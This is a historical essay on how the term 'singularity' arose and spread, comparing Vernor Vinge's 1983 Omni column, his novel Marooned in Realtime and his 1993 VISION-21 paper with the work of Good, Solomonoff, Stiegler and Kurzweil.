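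The case for Vinge rests on his combining the word "singularity" with the idea of superhuman intelligence. Socrates claims that the *Omni* page has the first use of the term in its present technological context. The Historical Dictionary's earliest quotation is consistent with this, but its definition is broader than Vinge's. It covers any point at which technology radically transforms society, "esp." the point at which machines outpace human intelligence. Ulam's sentence fits the broad part of that definition and is twenty-five years older. Vinge's column is therefore the earliest known example only of the narrower sense, which is the one he cared about.

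The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument and Vinge's 1983 column with the word. He also notes that people now often call the intelligence explosion itself "the singularity". In that usage, the word refers to Good's mechanism, which Vinge does not mention in the famous passage of his column.

Others could easily reach the idea on their own, as Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, did two years after the column in "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" (1985). He listed future milestones in AI and distinguished a machine about as capable as one person from one about as capable as the whole community of computer scientists, which is the distinction missing from Good's definition. He then worked out what would happen if machines did the research that makes machines faster. Each doubling of speed would take half as long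 as the one before, as in the story Yudkowsky told the Extropians thirteen years later, so if the first took four years, all of them together would take eight.

Solomonoff called the end of this series the "infinity point". He seems to have arrived at the idea independently, since he did not use Vinge's word and argued from equations rather than from an image, as Vinge had. His infinity point is also closer than Vinge's singularity to the mathematical meaning of "singularity", because a quantity in his equations becomes infinite at a definite time.

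## How much notice did the essay draw, and how did its idea become known?

Vinge's column drew little recorded attention in its first ten years, although *Omni* probably sold several hundred thousand copies of the issue. Two readers who later said where they had come across the idea both named his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. The word then spread mainly through his 1993 paper, and the column attracted attention again only after 2000.

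### The first ten years

Marvin Minsky was well placed to take up Vinge's forecast, since he wrote *Omni*'s First Word column three months after Vinge and also wrote the afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*. According to the University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*, his biggest fear in the afterword was of "programs which are programmed to make themselves grow increasingly powerful", which is close to Good's runaway. But he was commenting on the novella, and the Houston summary mentions neither Vinge's column nor the word "singularity". The afterword shows that a leading researcher worried about the same kind of machine, but it is not evidence that he had read the column.

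Other writers were bringing similar forecasts to the public. Smart credits three popular books with introducing general readers to the subject of accelerating technological change: Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1985), K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), about molecular-scale machines, and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), about robots. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that Moravec had reached much the same conclusion as his own *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1989), that machines would greatly exceed human intelligence. A reader who believed this in 1990 could have got the idea from any of these books without having heard of Vinge.

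The next writer known to have used the word in print in something like Vinge's sense was Marc Stiegler, a software developer and science fiction writer. *Analog* published his article "Hypermedia and the Singularity" in January 1989, according to Author Wars' *Hypermedia and the Singularity*. Stiegler argued that hypertext, meaning documents joined by links, would speed up the growth of knowledge. The article was nominated for the magazine's award for best fact article.

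Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction" followed in the April issue. An ordinary woman in the story accepts one new technology after another, starting with a pill that repairs her back. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a passage in which the speaker explains that Singularity is a time in the future "as envisioned by Vernor and Vinge". *Analog* printed Vinge's name as if it belonged to two people, although it had already serialised two of his novels.

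The speaker says the Singularity will come when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. In the quoted lines he doesn't mention minds greater than ours, so his version is closer to Ulam's report of von Neumann than to the column. He credits Vinge without naming a work. Stiegler could have read the column, but *Marooned in Realtime* is the likelier source, because SF Encyclopedia dates its serialisation in *Analog* to May–August 1986, less than three years earlier. Stiegler's two pieces are weak evidence that the word was in general use, because they come from one author in one magazine.

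### The novel as carrier

Stewart Brand, guest editor of a 1993 issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, was one of the readers who named the novel. In his introduction to *Technological Singularity*, the magazine's version of Vinge's paper, Brand wrote that the idea had haunted him since he first read of it in *Marooned in Realtime*. He had asked Vinge to write about his current views. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, and later sent Brand a revised version. The novel therefore led to the paper's most important early appearance in print.

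The other was Hal Finney, the programmer who helped to start the Extropians' debate of September 1998. Finney told the list on 12 September that he had first learned of the concept from the same book. He said the singularity in the novel seemed to come from technology that gave people something like telepathy and was binding them into a group mind, rather than from advanced artificial intelligence. Finney concluded that Vinge had originally thought of the singularity as arriving by routes other than AI. He did not mention the column, which was published three years before the novel and did not commit to one route.

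The novel, whose story depended on the Singularity, gave readers the column's main argument in clearer words. Brand (1999), in *The Clock of the Long Now*, quotes the characters' definition of the Singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The column had claimed only that realistic extrapolation would become impossible, and the definition adds that existing models would stop working. According to Brand, Vinge also wrote in a 1985 afterword that the event would really happen, within his readers' lifetime.

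### How the 1993 paper spread

Vinge presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" at the VISION-21 symposium, which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. A notice at the top of the paper let anyone copy, translate and distribute the whole article in any medium, as long as the notice stayed with it. NASA also made the paper available from its technical reports server. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version that winter.

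The magazine version also circulated on the internet. The Electronic Newsstand, which offered magazine articles through Gopher, a menu-based system for fetching documents, added a closing notice that forbade unauthorised copying. Vinge's own notice near the top of the same file allowed noncommercial copying of the complete text, and people evidently relied on his permission. One copy of the Newsstand file survives on a Hungarian website, and another copy of the article is on Moravec's site at Carnegie Mellon.

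Vinge wrote on his university page that he had been told of translations into Belarusian and Punjabi. The addresses he gave belong to a web-hosting site and a discount-code site. Such businesses sometimes offer translations to get a link from a university, so these two are poor evidence of readers in either language. Wiley included the article in *The Transhumanist Reader* in 2013, which is a better sign of lasting interest.

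The idea soon reached people outside science fiction. Brand reproduces a slide that Tom McKendree of the aerospace company Hughes Aircraft made in 1994 for discussions about military contracting. It shows a series of technologies, each more powerful than the last and each replaced sooner. Vinge explained the singularity in *Wired* in 1995, though Elon University says that interviewers in the early 1990s sought him out because of *True Names*. In April 1999 Salon described him as well known for his views on the singularity.

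### What the paper added to the column

In the Omni column, Vinge had predicted superhuman intelligence "soon". He was more specific in the 1993 paper, whose abstract begins "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" and forecasts the end of the human era shortly afterwards. Thirty years from the symposium was March 2023. Vinge noted that the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a forecast whose date could keep moving, he gave the range of 2005 to 2030. Elsewhere he wished he could view these events from a distance of a thousand years instead of twenty, which points to about 2013. The three remarks do not quite agree, but each is specific enough to check.

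Vinge based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported on an August 1992 workshop, held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants disagreed about how far the largest computers fell short of the human brain. A minority put the gap within a factor of 1,000. Most agreed with Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion.

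If hardware doubles in power every eighteen months, a factor of 1,000 takes about ten doublings, or fifteen years, so computers catch up in 2007. A factor of ten billion takes about thirty-three doublings, or fifty years, which leads to 2042. Vinge's window fits the majority's range closely. But he also expected the software to need many false starts, so thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. That should have moved his dates well past the majority's, yet his window opens only three years later than theirs and closes two years earlier.

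Vinge acknowledged that the largest estimate might be right. In that case, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it, and the singularity might never come.

In the paper, Vinge also made the column's phrase "greater than our own" more precise by separating "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He thought that considering strong superhumanity would give the best guesses about the world after the singularity.

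He also argued that nobody could prevent the event. He wrote that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He then gave several pages of proposals for computer scientists who wanted to extend human abilities, including letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, building interfaces that did not tie the user to one spot, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool. The paper thus discussed the field of its readers in computing, while the passage we know from the column is addressed to fiction writers.

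Vinge wrote in 1993 that ideas had taken decades to enter the general culture when he began his career, but that the delay now seemed more like eighteen months. His own term seems to have spread more slowly. It had been in print for ten years by then, and the next known use by another writer, in Stiegler's article, came six years after the Omni essay.

### Where the paper mentions the column

Vinge's 1993 paper mentions the column, "First Word", only once in the text and lists it last among thirty sources. The mention is in a sentence about how recognition of the coming cataclysm spread from the 1960s to the 1980s. The other three works cited there are all fiction: his own "Bookworm, Run!", a novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, and Greg Bear's "Blood Music". Vinge wrote that it seemed fair to call the event a singularity "for the purposes of this paper", as though he were choosing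 the name then, and didn't say that the column had introduced the word.

The link to the 1983 column was even weaker in the magazine version. *Whole Earth Review* cut the numbered references to twelve and listed the column at the end, under "Other Sources", so no sentence in the article cites it. People who knew Vinge only from these two versions had good reason to think he had named the singularity in 1993.

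The History of Information website largely conflates the column with the paper. It dates the column to January 1993 and says it is about "the first ultraintelligent machine", a phrase of Good's that the paper quotes. The rest of the entry consists mostly of quotations from the paper.

### The column's return after 2000

Vinge brought up the column himself in his January 2001 *Locus* interview. According to the dictionary's research record, a contributor called Treesong submitted that interview first and the *Omni* passage second. The editors do not date the submissions, but the order suggests that the interview led Treesong to the column.

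General coverage still overlooked the *Omni* essay. The *New York Times* profiled Vinge and his idea in the summer of 2001, and mindpixel recommended the profile to programmers in *Vinge and the Singularity*, a post on the technology news site Slashdot. The post names *True Names* and *A Fire Upon the Deep* as his works. Smart's history of the same year dates Vinge's introduction of the idea to 1982, the year of the Carnegie-Mellon panel, and does not mention *Omni*. In 2004 the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling attacked the idea in a lecture. He compared its enthusiasts to virus writers, passionate but loosely organised, and said a smooth line on a graph had mesmerised them. The Long Now Foundation's summary of the lecture quotes Vinge's 1993 paper.

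Kurzweil's 2005 book gave the column its most prominent citation up to then. He wrote that Vinge had described a rapidly approaching "technological singularity" in *Omni* in 1983 and in a novel in 1986. He gave the column and the novel only that one sentence, but opened that part of the chapter with a long quotation from the 1993 paper. The book also led many people to associate the word with Kurzweil. An April 2011 *New Yorker* passage quoted in the dictionary refers to what "Raymond Kurzweil" calls the Singularity and does not mention Vinge.

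Readers needed an old copy of the magazine or a good library to see the column until Socrates posted the scan on 14 May 2012. The dictionary now also links to an image of the page. In *Terrible Angels*, Broderick (2012) complained that other writers often denied Vinge the priority he deserved, and supported this with a quotation from the 1993 paper rather than the column.

Vinge's fiction still drew attention of its own after his death in March 2024. That June, the University of Houston broadcast a radio tribute that praised *True Names* for foreseeing cyberspace and hackers who bring down governments, but did not mention the singularity or the column. The talk lasted a few minutes and was about one book, so the omission is weak evidence of how people in general remembered him.

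### Which text popularised the term?

The surviving evidence for how "singularity" became popular mostly concerns texts other than Vinge's 1983 column, though the column is commonly credited with first popularising the word. Omni's circulation supports that account, since far more people could have seen the column than attended a symposium in Ohio. The column is also the first known use of the word in his sense, but that doesn't show that it made the word popular.

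| Year | Writer | Work of Vinge's named or quoted for the idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Stiegler, "The Gentle Seduction" | None, only his name |
| 1993 | Brand | *Marooned in Realtime* |
| 1998 | Finney | *Marooned in Realtime* |
| 1999 | Brand | The novels and their afterword |
| 2001 | Smart | The 1993 paper |
| 2004 | Sterling, in summary | The 1993 paper |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | The column, *Marooned in Realtime* and the 1993 paper |
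| 2012 | Socrates | The column |

Only the last two mention the column, and both wrote more than twenty years after it appeared. Reference works also tend to emphasize Vinge's 1993 paper. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry refers readers to it for a detailed account, and a biographical note on Kurzweil's website says Vinge is best known for his novels and that paper.

Smart's guess about numbers also suggests that very few *Omni* readers remembered the idea. He wrote in February 2001 that only a few tens of thousands of people had encountered it, mostly through the web. If *Omni* sold 500,000 copies in January 1983 and one buyer in twenty read the column and remembered it, that would be 25,000 people, about as many as Smart allowed for all sources combined. But Smart didn't explain how he reached his figure, and he may have forgotten about magazine readers.

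The evidence suggests that the term spread mainly through the novel until the 1993 paper made it widely known.

### What silence can prove

These texts are an uneven sample. Most of them are online, as was the 1993 paper, and a paper with many free copies attracts links and quotations that a page in an old magazine cannot. Volunteers built the dictionary's record, mostly from science fiction. The record has at least one gap, because it starts the word's later history with "The Gentle Seduction", three months after Stiegler's article had used the word in a title. People could also have talked about the column without writing anything down. A reader who disagreed with Vinge in 1983 would most naturally have sent a letter to *Omni*, and that letter might not have used the word "singularity".

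A failure to find mentions of the column from between 1983 and 1988 is strong evidence against wide discussion in print, but only weak evidence against a handful of remarks. Suppose that ten writers mentioned it, and that a search today has a one-in-five chance of finding each mention. The chance of finding none of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. With fifty such writers, it falls to about one in 70,000. The one-in-five figure is invented, and real mentions would not be independent of one another, but the pattern holds for any reasonable figure.

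### Why the column drew so little notice

The best-supported explanation is that the 1993 paper was easier to get than the 1983 essay. The paper's copying notice, the copies of it on several servers and the late date of the essay's scan all fit this explanation. But access cannot be the only reason, since *Marooned in Realtime* was not free either and still found readers who passed the idea on.

Vinge also did little to direct people to the column. He put it last in both lists of sources and did not claim credit for the word "singularity" in the paper. The column's lack of a title may also have made it harder to find, because "First Word" gives no hint of the subject. The wrong date at History of Information is consistent with that difficulty.

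Vinge's limited fame may have played a part. In February 1987 the San Diego Reader ran a cover story on David Brin, Raymond Feist and Greg Bear, three San Diego writers who ranked among the most successful in American science fiction. It did not choose Vinge, who taught in the same city and had finished serialising *Marooned in Realtime* six months earlier. However, the newspaper's choice depended on sales (Brin's latest novel had sold close to 400,000 copies), and Vinge already had admirers among people who worked with computers. Lou Aronica, who ran Bantam's science-fiction list, told the paper that the *New York Times Book Review* covered little science fiction and the *New York Review of Books* none. An idea that spread through novels and *Analog* was therefore unlikely to reach critics outside the field.

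*Omni*'s readers may also have taken the forecast as one more bold claim in a magazine full of them, or found it absurd. Nobody has produced a reader's reaction from 1983 that supports either guess.
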